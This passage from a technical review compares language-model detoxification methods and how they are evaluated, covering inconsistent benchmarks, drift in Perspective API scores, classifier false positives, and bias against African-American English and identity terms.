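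The near-zero result for fluency in Russian is weak evidence about English. No Russian collection of human acceptability judgements existed, so the fluency classifier was trained on sentences that a program had damaged at random. The English classifier was trained on human judgements, and it reached 0.54 in the ParaGeDi study and 0.41 in *AuthorMix* (2026), a paper on imitating an author's style.

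Similarity and perplexity again matched human ratings poorly on newer models' output. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, collected English detoxifications from GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and fine-tuned BART models. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.19 with human ratings of meaning, and GPT-2's perplexity had none with ratings of fluency. The usual score combining style, similarity and fluency had a correlation of −0.18, slightly worse than guessing. The correlation was 0.62 for GPT-4's overall ratings, but only 0.13 for its fluency ratings.

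*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared three joint scores in nine languages, using human ratings of 20 systems. The older J came last in every language. The paper's version of J replaced the fluency classifier with a measure of overlap with a human rewrite, so this is only indirect evidence about the J in the ParaGeDi study. The better scores compare each output with both the toxic source and a human rewrite, so someone must write the rewrites first.

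### Why two comparisons of the same systems disagree

Hallinan and colleagues compared CondBERT, MaRCo and ParaGeDi on three collections of offensive text when they introduced MaRCo. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) used the same collections to compare all three systems with their own method. The next table shows the results for DynaHate, a set of hateful sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier.

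| | CondBERT | MaRCo | ParaGeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallinan and colleagues** | | | |
| Average toxicity score | 0.293 | 0.277 | 0.323 |
| Similarity (BERTScore) | 0.950 | 0.936 | 0.912 |
| Perplexity | 200 | 129 | 240 |
| **Bhan and colleagues** | | | |
| Average toxicity score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Similarity (sentence embeddings) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Words kept | 64% | 68% | 31% |
| Perplexity relative to the source | 1.37 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

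MaRCo removed the most toxicity in the first comparison but by far the least in the second. ParaGeDi's text was the least fluent in the first but the most fluent in the second. Human ratings also differed between the two studies. Raters in the first judged MaRCo's version less toxic than CondBERT's 2.2 times as often as they judged it more toxic. In the second, five annotators read 20 texts from each of three collections and found CondBERT's output the least toxic on two of them.

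Differences in set-up could explain this. Bhan and colleagues kept only texts that a classifier had recognised as toxic, which removes many of the subtle cases that MaRCo was designed for. They also measured toxicity with another classifier, while Hallinan and colleagues used Perspective API. In the first comparison, ParaGeDi ran without beam search and reranking. The ablation shows that both matter, and that beam search is especially important for fluency.

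The results for meaning depend on how similarity is measured. ParaGeDi scored lowest on BERTScore, which matches words one by one and so favours systems that leave most of the sentence unchanged. Bhan and colleagues also conclude that ParaGeDi strays furthest from the source. It did keep the smallest share of words in their tests, but of the three systems, its sentence embeddings were the closest to the source's, or tied for closest, on every collection. This pattern could mean that ParaGeDi says the same thing in other words, or that it stays on the subject but changes the claim, and neither measure can distinguish the two.

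Their own method uses a classifier to find the words that contribute most to a text being classified as toxic. BERT then replaces those words, while a search keeps the embedding of the whole text close to that of the original. On DynaHate, the method reached a similarity of 0.86 and made about 83% of the texts non-toxic, while CondBERT made 92% non-toxic. Including the source text in the search is a sensible way to address ParaGeDi's main weakness. The size of the gain is uncertain because the search and the evaluation used similar sentence embeddings.

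### Too little change or too much

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, asked people which kind of error they mind more. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote 60 offensive texts twice, once when given the harmful words and told to change only those, and once when free to rewrite the whole sentence. All 31 raters compared every pair without knowing which version was which.

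Raters preferred the free rewrite for 39 texts and the local edit for 15, with no clear preference for the other six. The most common reason for choosing a free rewrite was that the local edit had left too much harm (36%), while the most common reason for choosing a local edit was that the free rewrite had changed too much (42%).

The preference depended strongly on how offensive the text was. For the 30 texts that Park had classed as strongly offensive, local edits won 14 times and free rewrites 13 times. For the 30 mild texts, local edits won once and free rewrites 26 times. Perhaps mild texts more often offend through what they claim than through a single word, so replacing the marked words leaves the offence in place. Nobody independently checked Park's division into strong and mild, and all the rewrites came from one model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

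Park also scored 30 of the pairs automatically using a weighted sum of toxicity reduction and similarity. Local edits won 87% of the comparisons when the score included only similarity and 23% when it included only toxicity reduction.

Shao and colleagues use a similar sum to choose among candidate rewrites, with a weight $\lambda$ on non-toxicity and $1-\lambda$ on similarity to the source. This corrects a flaw in ParaGeDi's reranker, which ignores the source, but someone has to choose the weight, and that choice can change which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate has a non-toxicity of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.95, and another has 0.95 and 0.65. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the first wins, by 0.825 to 0.80. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the second wins, by 0.83 to 0.80.

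## Which methods reduce toxicity most when a model continues a prompt?

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, which introduced LTLA, has the widest comparison of methods on GPT-2 Large. The comparison uses the standard test on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. LTLA ranks first and its predecessor TRACE second, but most of the results come from older papers, and Perspective API has changed since then.

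The table also covers methods that train the base model. DAPT trains it further on non-toxic web pages. PPO and Quark use reinforcement learning to reward it for non-toxic text, and DPO trains it to prefer the better of two texts. MuCoLa repeatedly revises a whole continuation without changing the model's weights. The version below sorts the rows by the year the figures first appeared and adds the unsteered result from the DExperts paper.

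| Year | Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Plain GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2021 | PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2021 | DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2021 | GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2021 | DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
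| 2022 | FUDGE | 0.302 | 0.371 | 12.97 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 2022 | MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 2022 | PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2025 | Plain GPT-2 | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2025 | DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2025 | LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

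### Two baselines for the same model

Weng and colleagues compiled most of these rows for their paper on TRACE. They took the figures for PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts from Liu and colleagues, and those for FUDGE, MuCoLa, PPO and Quark from two 2022 papers. They ran DPO and TRACE themselves. The LTLA paper repeats their figures and adds its own.

Compared with the 2021 score for unsteered GPT-2, 0.527, DAPT reduces toxicity and PPLM barely changes it. Compared with the other unsteered score, 0.385, both methods seem to make GPT-2 more toxic. The two unsteered runs have nearly the same perplexity and diversity, so probably the text was similar and the scoring changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) warned about such scoring changes in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. When they rescored the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, with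 a newer version of Perspective, the ranking of the models changed.

Comparisons within the same paper are the safest. In the 2021 results, DExperts lowered average maximum toxicity by 40%, GeDi by 31%, DAPT by 19% and PPLM by 1%. Liu and colleagues also had human raters compare pairs of continuations for 120 prompts, and the raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than each alternative. Its margin over plain GPT-2 was only 10 percentage points, although toxicity probability had fallen by 75%. Both figures can be right because the raters judged single continuations, not the worst of 25.

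PPLM's poor result is less certain. PPLM took 25 seconds per continuation, so Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts and chose its settings using twenty prompts. It did better when Welbl and colleagues tested it on another model.

In the 2025 results, DPO lowered average maximum toxicity by 53%, TRACE by 58% and LTLA by 61%. LTLA's lead over TRACE is uncertain. The TRACE results exactly match those in the earlier paper, so Perspective may have scored the two methods' texts at different times. Also, TRACE's hidden Markov model was trained on text that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, while LTLA's was trained on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts' training prompts, which resemble the test more closely.

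Comparing the 2021 and 2025 rows directly exaggerates the progress. If the change in scoring lowered every method's toxicity score by the same proportion as GPT-2's, DExperts would score about 0.23 on the newer scale instead of 0.314, and TRACE's lead would shrink from 0.15 to 0.07. This correction is crude, since a new version of a classifier may lower scores more for some kinds of text than for others.

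The table has no 2022 baseline for PPO and Quark. If plain GPT-2 scored 0.527 in the 2022 run, PPO reduced toxicity by 59% and Quark by 63%, about as much as LTLA. If it scored 0.385, the reductions were 43% and 49%. We therefore can't tell from the table whether TRACE and LTLA beat reinforcement learning. DPO is the only competing trained method that Weng and colleagues ran themselves.

FUDGE's average maximum toxicity of 0.302 is oddly low given that 37% of prompts had a maximum of at least 0.5. The other prompts must have averaged less than 0.19. That is possible, but DExperts has a similar average and a toxicity probability of only 0.128, so one of FUDGE's figures may be an error.

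The 2025 results don't include two strong competitors, RAD and simple filtering. Deng and Raffel's RAD lowered toxicity from almost the same baseline to 0.148 at one strength and 0.099 at a higher one. It therefore matched or beat LTLA, although the higher strength raised perplexity by 77%. Welbl and colleagues found that simple filtering cut toxicity probability by 89% on a different model. DPO cut it by 90% and TRACE by 94%.

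### Is low perplexity a warning sign?

PPO, Quark, DPO and FUDGE all have lower perplexity than plain GPT-2. Weng and colleagues cross out these values in their table, arguing that low perplexity together with low diversity often means repetitive text.

DPO made the model's continuations less varied. Their Dist-3, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 52.1 to 39.5, compared with 52.5 for TRACE. But DPO scored highest for fluency when Weng and colleagues repeated the test on Google's Gemma 2B and asked GPT-4o mini to rate the output from 1 to 5. It scored 3.94, against 3.76 for the unsteered model and 3.72 for TRACE.

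PPO and Quark have a Dist-3 of 0.84, the same as DExperts, so repetition is unlikely to explain why their perplexity is about half of GPT-2's. The 2022 paper may have calculated perplexity differently. Deng and Raffel give a perplexity of 11.3 for plain GPT-2 Large, less than half the value in the table. Compared with that figure, PPO's 14.27 would be an increase.

### Why GeDi reads well in one paper and badly in another

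Raters in GeDi's own paper saw no loss of quality, but GeDi's perplexity was more than twice GPT-2's in Liu and colleagues' test. Much of the conflict probably comes from the two papers' different methods for choosing each token.

Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model to keep the comparison fair, because GeDi's filter concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which tends to improve quality but reduce variety. To penalize repetition, they shifted or scaled the logits so that the highest was 10, then divided the logits of words already in the text by 1.2. If the top token was a repeated word, its logit fell to 8.3, which made it about five times less likely relative to a new word.

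Liu and colleagues instead used nucleus sampling. According to their list of settings, GeDi kept its repetition penalty, while the other methods had none. The penalty affects greedy decoding only when it changes which token is most likely, but it changes the odds at every step of sampling, including the odds of words like "the" and "of", which ordinary prose has to repeat. GeDi had the highest share of distinct words in the 2021 results (0.62, compared with 0.58 for GPT-2), as one would expect from such a penalty.

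Their GeDi may also have steered harder than necessary. The list includes the standard filter threshold of 0.8 but not the bias towards "non-toxic" that Krause and colleagues added for detoxification.

GeDi's filter can do more damage under sampling than under greedy decoding. In an invented example, sensible words have 95% of the probability after steering, and thirty odd words share the other 5%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 would drop all the odd words. But GeDi's filter acts first, keeping the tokens that the guide scores as safest until their probabilities add up to 20%. If those tokens are the thirty odd words and one sensible word with 15%, the odd words now have a quarter of the remaining probability, and still have a sixth after nucleus sampling. A text of twenty tokens would contain about three of them on average, whereas greedy decoding would pick the sensible word every time. DExperts'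 shortened candidate list prevents this problem with sampling.

Human raters also noticed the loss of quality under sampling. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, models had to continue positive prompts in a negative tone. Raters found GeDi nearly as good as DExperts at producing the tone, but much worse in fluency and relevance to the prompt. Even with greedy decoding, GeDi's text was not always as good as GPT-2's. When Krause and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL towards four news topics, raters scored the guided text slightly lower for language quality on all four, by 0.05 to 0.23 points.

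The average perplexity may still make the typical text look worse than it is, because a few outliers can raise it. For example, if 95 texts have a perplexity of 25 and five have 725, the average is 60. Liu and colleagues found such outliers in PPLM's output when they steered sentiment, but they don't report how GeDi's values were distributed.

A rerun from 2026 also suggests that decoding matters. Saglam and Kalogerias used a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so the most likely token is nearly always chosen. On 1,199 difficult prompts, GeDi had an average maximum toxicity of 0.297 and DExperts 0.527, the reverse of their order in 2021. GeDi's perplexity was 7.5 and DExperts' was 4.2, so GeDi's text was much more predictable than in the 2021 test but still less predictable than DExperts'. The prompts also differed, so the reversal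 can't be attributed to temperature alone, but it shows that neither method is better in every setting.

### Continuations of a thousand tokens

The continuations in the standard test are only about a sentence long. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* also tests LTLA on 1,000-token continuations, with a hidden Markov model lookahead of 128 tokens. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, while perplexity stayed at about 13.7 and Dist-3 went from 0.948 to 0.943. "Average toxicity" fell from 0.226 to 0.006. These figures are probably toxicity probabilities, since the paper uses the same label for the short-text results of 0.254 and 0.015, which its full table lists as probabilities.

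Plain GPT-2 scored slightly lower for toxicity over 1,000 tokens than over 20, although a longer text has more room for an insult. A single insult may affect a long text's score less, so the test could miss it. The experiment included no other steering method, so it doesn't show how much GeDi's weaker steering of later tokens reduces its effectiveness in practice.

### Detoxifying a model with text from another

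Because DExperts' guides must share the base model's vocabulary, a new family of models usually needs new guides. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, use a similar contrast between models only once, to produce a training text that can detoxify other models:

1. They fine-tune GPT-2 XL on 25,150 hateful sentences to get a toxic copy.
2. They generate 640 texts of up to 256 tokens, favouring tokens that the original model finds more likely than the toxic copy does. A token is eligible only if the original gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability.
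3. They fine-tune the target model on these texts. Afterwards it writes without a guide, so generation takes no extra time per token.

The published examples look like ordinary web text about baseball, climate research or a motorcycle tour. To explain why such text should reduce toxicity, Lu and colleagues approximate the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a text $x$:

$$\log P_{\text{base}}(x) - \log P_{\text{toxic}}(x) \;\approx\; (\theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{toxic}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{base}}(x)$$

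Here $\theta$ is a model's weights, and the gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $x$ moves them. Training on a text with a large difference therefore pushes the weights away from those of the toxic copy. The approximation requires the two copies to be close together, and it applies only to GPT-2 XL. Other models have different weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether the text works on them.

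Lu and colleagues tested this on 940 sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of subtly hateful statements about social groups. The results can't be compared with those from RealToxicityPrompts. The baselines included a version of DExperts that uses only a toxic model, and LM-Steer, which learns from toxic text how to shift the base model's word embeddings. The table gives the toxicity probability, scored by Perspective, for the kinds of groups that the hateful training sentences covered.

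| Method | GPT-2 XL | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Training on ordinary GPT-2 XL text | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| LM-Steer | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, toxic model only | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| UniDetox, low learning rate | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| UniDetox, high learning rate | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

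The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. At the high rate, UniDetox did best on three of the four models. The paper says it also did best on Falcon, but DExperts had lower toxicity there in both this table and the main results. In the main results, which use a classifier called Detoxify, DExperts scored 0.30 and UniDetox scored 0.33.

Training OPT at a low learning rate on ordinary GPT-2 XL text, generated without contrast against a toxic model, lowered its toxicity probability from 0.68 to 0.48. Some of UniDetox's effect on OPT may therefore come from training it to write more like GPT-2. Adding the contrast at the same learning rate lowered the probability further, to 0.37. Lu and colleagues did not test ordinary text at the high learning rate, where UniDetox got its best results.

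The high rate also did more damage to LLaMA2, lowering its Dist-3 from 0.45 to 0.27 and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, from 41.7% to 36.3%. With DExperts, Dist-3 was 0.41 and MMLU accuracy was 39.7%. At the low rate, UniDetox preserved more diversity but barely detoxified LLaMA2.

### Settings tuned on one model

The best guidance strength for DExperts varied between models in these tests. Lu and colleagues tuned it separately for each one, allowing a perplexity at most 10% above UniDetox's highest, and chose 0.1 for GPT-2 XL, 1.8 for OPT and 1.5 for the other two. At 1.8, perplexity was 26 on OPT but 69 on GPT-2 XL. LM-Steer's results also varied between models, with one setting giving a perplexity of 52 on OPT and 10 on LLaMA2.

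This tuning rule weakens the comparison on GPT-2 XL. DExperts was barely applied, because its strength of 0.1 was a twentieth of what Liu and colleagues used. It also ran without the civil model, which would probably have allowed a higher strength. The full version of DExperts might have done considerably better.

UniDetox's settings carried over better. Lu and colleagues chose the number of training steps on GPT-2 XL and used it unchanged for the other models. At the high learning rate, UniDetox lowered toxicity on all of them. At the low rate, however, Falcon's perplexity rose from 10.7 to 31.6, and the toxicity probability of LLaMA2's instruction-tuned chat version, as scored by Detoxify, rose from 0.39 to 0.44.

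*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reruns DExperts on GPT-2 with the original guides but lowers the strength from the published 2.0 to 1.5 to make the text more natural.

### Results on newer models

TRACE also outperformed DPO on Gemma 2B. In Weng and colleagues' test on 1,000 prompts, TRACE lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.189, while DPO lowered it to 0.222. TRACE did nearly as well, at 0.195, when its hidden Markov model was trained on a tenth as many samples.

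The gain was smaller when the LTLA paper applied its method to Qwen2-VL, a model that describes images. The paper reports that maximum toxicity on a collection of hateful memes fell from 0.249 to 0.188. But the steered model was also told to avoid toxic language, and that instruction alone lowered the figure to 0.224, so steering accounts for only a little more than half of the reduction.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B. They reran all the older methods because Perspective changes over time. Their own method, TIDE, alters the prompt's embeddings rather than the next-token probabilities. It tries small random changes to the embeddings, generates a continuation for each, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the toxicity score. It stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5.

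In the reported results, TIDE usually offered the best balance of toxicity and fluency at low temperatures. But TIDE can use the scorer that is later used to evaluate its output, an advantage that GeDi and DExperts don't have. It also requires several complete continuations at each step. Rejection sampling could use the same scorer and the same amount of computation, so it is the natural comparison for TIDE.

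Other work from 2026 is hard to compare with these results. Shao and colleagues still use GPT-2 XL, OPT, Falcon and LLaMA2, the same four models as UniDetox. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses RealToxicityPrompts but scores the output with Detoxify instead of Perspective, and its baselines include DPO but not GeDi or DExperts.

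## Can a toxicity classifier be trusted to guide and grade the same text?

Steering makes text more likely if the guiding classifier scores it as safe. Much of that text is civil, but some is toxic in ways the classifier misses, and stronger steering produces more of both. When the same classifier also grades the output, as it can with TIDE, the toxic text it misses is counted as a success. The review *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this problem in training, in choosing among finished candidates and in automatic prompt improvement.

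Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and give harmless text a high toxicity score. Steering then removes that text, and a grader with the same flaw counts its removal as an improvement.

### What a separate grader repairs

Dale and colleagues trained their guide's classifier and their grader on separate sets of comments. A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose each classifier's toxicity score for a text is a sum of independent parts:

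$$\text{guide} = t + b + e_1 \qquad\qquad \text{grader} = t + b + e_2$$

Here $t$ is how toxic the text really is, $b$ is a bias that both classifiers learned from similar labels, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the guide's and the grader's own random errors. If these parts are normally distributed, choosing texts with low guide scores lowers each part of that score in proportion to its variance. For example, if the variances of $t$, $b$ and $e_1$ are 4, 1 and 1, and the average guide score falls by 6 points, then 4 points are a real reduction in toxicity, 1 comes from the shared bias and 1 from the guide's own errors. The measured improvement would be 6 points if the guide also graded the texts, and 5 with a separate grader.

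Separate training data therefore removes only half of the exaggeration in this example. The rest comes from $b$, and adding more comments from the same website, labelled under the same instructions, would not remove it.

Classifiers from different companies can share errors too. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, had four language models label 3,728 short test sentences as hateful or not. All four were wrong together on 26 sentences, compared with about three expected if their errors had been independent within each type of sentence. In 24 of the 26, the models flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage", which the test labels as non-hateful because it targets no protected group. The models applied a broader definition of hate than the test's, so a majority vote would not have corrected these errors.

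Checking a result with several classifiers is still worthwhile. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) rescored its models' output with four, one of which had supplied the reward during training. The main comparison held under all four, but one method's advantage over standard training ranged from about fourfold to about tenfold. Two of the classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's comments, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence.

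Using several guides may also help. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a model against probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal vectors, and then tested whether other probes could still detect toxicity. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, those other probes scored 0.938 after the model was trained against one probe and 0.994 after it was trained against ten. Training against probes cut the share of toxic output from 0.23 to about 0.15, while training against an ordinary text classifier cut it to 0.11.

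### When most alarms are false

Welbl and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of classifier scores with human judgement. They combined training-data filtering, output filtering and PPLM. The table gives the toxicity probability measured by Perspective API.

| Version | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
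| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Training and output filters | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

By this measure the problem is almost solved, and adding PPLM to the two filters brings no further improvement. To see whether people agreed, the team collected ratings for 300 continuations from each version. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Because high-scoring texts had become rare, the team included extra ones in the sample and corrected the averages for this.

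On average, human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the methods became stronger or were combined. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective flagged as likely toxic were false positives.

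The published examples include a description of a Belgian-style beer (0.90) and an advertisement for lessons on the double bass and bassoon (0.95). Three of the seven examples contain the letters "ass" inside a harmless word ("glass", "massive", "bassoon"), but that is too few to establish a cause. However, Welbl and colleagues warn that the standard test, which stops after 20 tokens, can cut a word short and leave a fragment like "ass" that sets off the classifier.

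Much of the pattern would appear even if the classifier were equally good on every model's text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. In such a collection, a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 1% of a model's output is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of

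$$\frac{0.75}{0.25}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.03$$

which is a probability of about 3%. The calculation assumes that the classifier separates toxic from harmless text as well in a model's output as in online comments. As a model gets cleaner, false alarms make up more of what remains, and lowering the score further removes mostly harmless text. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether further reductions would lower toxicity as people judge it.

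For individual texts, the correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.17 with both filters. It returned to 0.49 when PPLM was added, but that result is unreliable because only three of that version's texts were in the highest band.

The human ratings are also imperfect. Agreement among annotators was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect, and they were unsure how to treat satire, quoted abuse and rudeness towards Nazis. In addition, 62% of annotators said at some point that the work harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

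### Lost coverage of groups and dialects

Names of social groups were common among the false alarms. In the unmodified model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts and 4.1% of flagged texts (those with a toxicity score above 0.5). In the output of the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged texts. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

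The filter also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. Before filtering, its loss on Wikipedia sentences was nearly the same for actresses (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but afterwards it was higher for actresses. Among the four ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards.

Dialect had a similar effect. African-American English made up only 0.07% of the documents in the training data, and the unmodified model already predicted tweets in this dialect less well than tweets in White-aligned English. Filtering widened the gap. Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English and 15.4% of those in White-aligned English.

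When Welbl and colleagues used these tweets as prompts for the filtered model, its toxicity probability according to the classifier was 0.22 after African-American English and 0.14 after White-aligned English. Human raters saw no such difference, with average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively (standard errors 0.03 and 0.04). Each average covers only 100 texts, so the human evaluation could have missed a small difference, but at least part of the gap in the classifier's scores is classifier error.

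These coverage results come mainly from filtering the training data. An output filter hardly changes the loss, even if it is badly biased. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filtered model then gives each text at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability, so for a text of $n$ tokens the loss per token can rise by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

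With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18, so a filter could reject practically every text about actresses without raising the loss on those texts by more than that. The strictest training filter raised the loss on the least toxic web documents by about the same amount, 0.17. A small rise in loss for one group therefore does not rule out bias, although a large rise is evidence of it.

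### The same bias in steering

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested steering directly by applying PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments (DAPT) and an output filter to a medium-sized GPT-2. They trained their guides and classifiers on Civil Comments, excluding comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic.

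The dialect comparison used pairs of tweets with the same content, one in African-American English and one in White-aligned English. The evaluation also used 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perspective had scored all these tweets as non-toxic, so a good detoxification method should not make the model worse at predicting them.

Every method Xu and colleagues measured raised perplexity on tweets in White-aligned English, and raised it more on tweets in African-American English and tweets that mention minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minority identities. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. This ratio climbed to almost 400 as they raised GeDi's guidance strength.

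The direction of this effect is more informative than its size, and the figure does not mean that the steered model writes one dialect 400 times worse. Perplexity multiplies the inverse probabilities of all the tokens, and GeDi raises the guide's values to a power, so a modest bias grows roughly exponentially with the strength. The main comparison used a strength of 0.3 because the usual 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

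Crowdworkers then compared each method's continuations of 50 half-tweets in each dialect with those of unsteered GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but all except DAPT also reduced fluency, and more than 80% of the raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic. Quality was consistently lower after African-American English prompts, mostly because the models changed the subject. Raters preferred GeDi for topic relevance only half as often after these prompts as after White-aligned ones. One GeDi continuation read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

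Some of GeDi's poor quality probably comes from combining its filter with random sampling, but this does not explain why the quality depended on the dialect.

The output filter has no perplexity result because Xu and colleagues treated it as a step after generation. Perplexity would have revealed little anyway, given the bound above. The crowdworkers did evaluate the filter, and its text also became less relevant after African-American English prompts.

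### From skewed labels to missing words

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to two features of the training data. Raters who don't know African-American English often mislabel harmless comments written in it as toxic. Abusive comments also frequently target minorities, so the names of these groups are more common in toxic comments, even when every label is correct.

An invented collection of 10,000 comments, 1,000 toxic and 9,000 civil, shows how the second problem affects steering. The word "gay" appears in 20 of the toxic comments and 36 of the civil ones. Most comments with the word are therefore civil, but it appears in 2% of toxic comments and only 0.4% of civil ones. A guide that compares the two styles will tend to assign the word a probability five times as high in the toxic style as in the civil one.

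DExperts at strength 2 would then multiply the word's probability by $0.2^2$, or 0.04. GeDi at strength 30 would make the word about 200 trillion times less likely relative to a neutral word if it came first in the text, and about 12 times less likely if it came tenth. Real guides also use the context, so they may classify the friendly phrase "a proud gay father" as non-toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues recount that, in Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

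A prompt that already contains such a word creates another problem. GeDi steers harder when the text so far looks toxic, so it may push the model towards any safer subject after a harmless sentence about a gay couple. This would fit the topic changes the crowdworkers noticed, but nobody has tested it.

Xu and colleagues did not retrain their guides on corrected labels either. Their account is plausible, since earlier research supports each step, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of biased labels from the effect of differences between news comments and tweets. African-American English may have been rarer in the comments. Testing the same guide before and after retraining it on corrected labels would show how much the labels matter.

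### Possible remedies

Weaker steering is the remedy with the most direct evidence, since the gap between dialects grew with GeDi's steering strength. But it also leaves more toxic text, so it reduces one problem by worsening the other.

Better labels would address the cause. Researchers can tell annotators which dialect a comment's author probably uses before they rate it, and can replace a single toxicity label with more specific questions. Xu and colleagues point out that this can make labelling more expensive. They describe training methods that try to ignore misleading patterns in existing labels as "still far from perfect". Welbl and colleagues recommend using separate test sets for different kinds of toxicity and measuring coverage of groups and dialects alongside toxicity.

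Changes to Perspective suggest that retraining can correct some errors. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic. Words such as "black" and "white" were common in them. The score of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Another 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, including several with unusual compound swear words that the old version had missed. Human raters did not relabel all these prompts, but the examples look like improvements.

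Newer systems still have this problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) swapped the names of majority and minority groups in otherwise identical sentences and scored each version with commercial moderation services. In non-hateful sentences, most minority names received higher hate scores, though some differences were small. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found moderate to strong bias against African-American English.

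### A grader that changes and then disappears

Retraining fixed some of Perspective's errors, but it meant that old and new scores could not be compared. Jigsaw did not announce every update, and users could not choose an earlier version. In the rescored dataset, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a reduction of 46%, though the text of the paper gives 49%. The number of full sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

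This soon affected published comparisons. UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model's output distribution, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.332 in a paper from late 2022. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text and got 0.236. The 2022 paper had compared UDDIA with older results copied from the DExperts study, as did some of the tables that mix scores from different years. Rescoring all the texts together made UDDIA look worse relative to the other methods, and DAPT look better.

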